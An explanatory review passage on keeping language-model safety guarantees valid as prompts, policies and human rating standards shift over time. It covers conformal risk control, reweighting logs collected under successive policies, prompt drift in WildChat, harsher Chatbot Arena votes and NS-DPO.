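The paper's medical question-answering experiment tests generalized conformal risk control, not the cap. This separate component sets a confidence threshold and deletes claims below it. Prinster and colleagues applied it to existing GPT-3.5-Turbo responses, which GPT-4o had broken into individual claims. The share of false claims among those remaining stayed at or below every target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. No policy changed, and the calibration and test questions were random splits of one dataset.

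The researchers tested the cap itself on choosing training data and on a synthetic problem modeled on designing biological molecules. In the second test, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences, and the cap let the researchers control how often these broke the rules. Without the cap, over 80% eventually did. Neither test used prompts from people.

### Correcting for a series of updates

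An organization that repeatedly updates its model collects its log under several policies, each of which depended on the results of earlier ones. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) correct for this form of policy-induced shift by considering the different orders in which the records could have occurred.

In an example with one logged response and one possible next response, the old policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the new policy gives each 0.5. The probability that the old policy produced the logged response and the new policy the other is $0.8\times0.5=0.40$. The reverse has probability $0.2\times0.5=0.10$. In the estimate of the new policy's risk, the logged response gets a weight of $0.10/(0.40+0.10)=0.2$. The next response gets 0.8, and the method assumes the worst possible outcome for it. With more records,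 the weight on the unknown outcome shrinks.

Ten records can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, so the method approximates the weights. It makes a table of the probability that each policy gives to each response, then rescales the table until each row and each column sums to 1.

The method also has to choose among versions of the new policy that differ, for example, in how often they refuse to answer. It simulates how far it might underestimate the risk of any version, adds that margin to every estimate, and considers only versions whose adjusted estimates are within the tolerance. If there are none, it uses a known safe policy. As the log grows, the probability of choosing a version whose risk exceeds the tolerance falls to the permitted level or below.

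A full calculation of each order's probability would include the probabilities of the prompts. Guo and colleagues assume that all prompts come from the same distribution, so these probabilities cancel, just as the environment's probabilities do in ordinary importance weighting. If a new topic becomes popular between updates, the prompt probabilities no longer cancel and the weights are wrong. The weights also can't correct an outdated outcome, such as a "harmless" label on a response that people would now call harmful.

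In November 2026, Guo and colleagues reported two experiments with language models. In one, a series of models, each trained further than the last, answered safety questions and could refuse when unsure. The method kept the error rate among answered questions within the 10% tolerance at least as often as guaranteed. However, the researchers had fixed the series in advance, so earlier results didn't influence later models. The other experiment filtered medical claims and didn't change the policy. The questions and the standard of correctness stayed the same in both.

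### How much do prompts and standards change?

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured how prompts changed in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They scored the similarity between sets of prompts from 0 to 1. Random samples scored 0.96, but sets from different periods scored 0.54 on average. Later prompts tended to be longer, with more detailed instructions.

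GPT-4o preferred models whose training data ran up to the test period in 44% of comparisons and models trained only on prompts from earlier periods in 37%, and the gap tended to widen as the older data aged. A change of users mattered much more. When models trained on one group of users, such as early adopters who wrote few prompts, were tested on another group's prompts, they lost 87% of comparisons to models trained on that other group. Yet prompts from different groups were slightly more similar, at 0.61, than prompts from different periods. A developer who monitors only the similarity of prompts could therefore badly misjudge the loss in performance. The comparisons measured the overall quality of responses, so they don't show how much more harmful the responses became.

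Users' standards can change even if a model doesn't. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two anonymous models. They used only models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. For a given pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose among individual voters, so a change in who voted can't fully explain the increase. Across fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it went from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. A developer who required this share to stay below 20% would have approved these models in 2023 and rejected them in 2024.

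Comparisons were steadier, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This is a reason to test a candidate against the reference model with the same raters at the same time, though both models could then fall below an acceptable standard together. To keep an absolute limit, a developer can mix old responses into each new batch for rating and see whether people now judge them more harshly. Chen and colleagues tried a similar correction, which used votes on other models to estimate the change in standards and cut the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. These votes concern quality in general, so standards of harm may change faster, more slowly or in a different direction.

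### Training and testing under drift

Developers can account for changing preferences when they train a model. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) introduced NS-DPO, which trains a model directly on comparisons between responses but gives older comparisons less weight. With a discount of 0.95 per time step, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 steps. The paper simulated drift by switching the source of the preferences, for example from US to German survey answers. A Llama 2 model trained with NS-DPO predicted the latest preferences correctly over 60% of the time, against about 55% for standard training. When preferences changed abruptly near the end of the data, the gap reached as much as 20 percentage points.

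Chen and colleagues have since found stable rankings, which suggests that such reversals may be uncommon in everyday use. If so, discounting old comparisons would waste useful data. Opinions on contested subjects may change more. NS-DPO also assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same, and it has no safety test.

Several experiments from 2026 test risk guarantees under changing conditions, but for a fixed model that answers only when it is confident enough. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold meant to keep errors at 10% allowed an error rate of 20.3% after a change in how the prompts asked for reasoning. Recalibrating on a few hundred new labeled examples reduced the rate to 6.7%.

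Other methods adjust as outcomes arrive. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports that on data ordered by date or source, a fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 tests, while an adaptive threshold missed it in 1. On entirely different datasets, both thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 runs. The model was wrong on at least 40% of the new examples, so it could meet a 10% target only by refusing to answer most of them. In *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), which used constructed shifts in medical and mathematical questions, some fixed methods failed in all ten runs, while a method whose guarantees hold at every step never failed.

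Adaptive guarantees can be weaker than they seem. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) studies methods that predict an upper limit on the risk of each response and adjust it after the actual risk is observed. The share of responses that exceed their limits approaches the target over time, no matter how the prompts change. But the limits rise if responses become more harmful, so the guarantee can hold while harm increases. Users are protected only if a high limit triggers some action, such as human review. The methods also require the actual risk of each response, which an expert may have to judge.

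None of these studies tests whether a newly trained model that has passed a safety test stays within its limit as real prompts and standards change. Researchers could test part of this with WildChat's dated conversations. They could train and approve a model on the early months, then have people rate the harm in its responses to prompts from later months. Including some of the model's early responses would reveal any change in the raters' standards.
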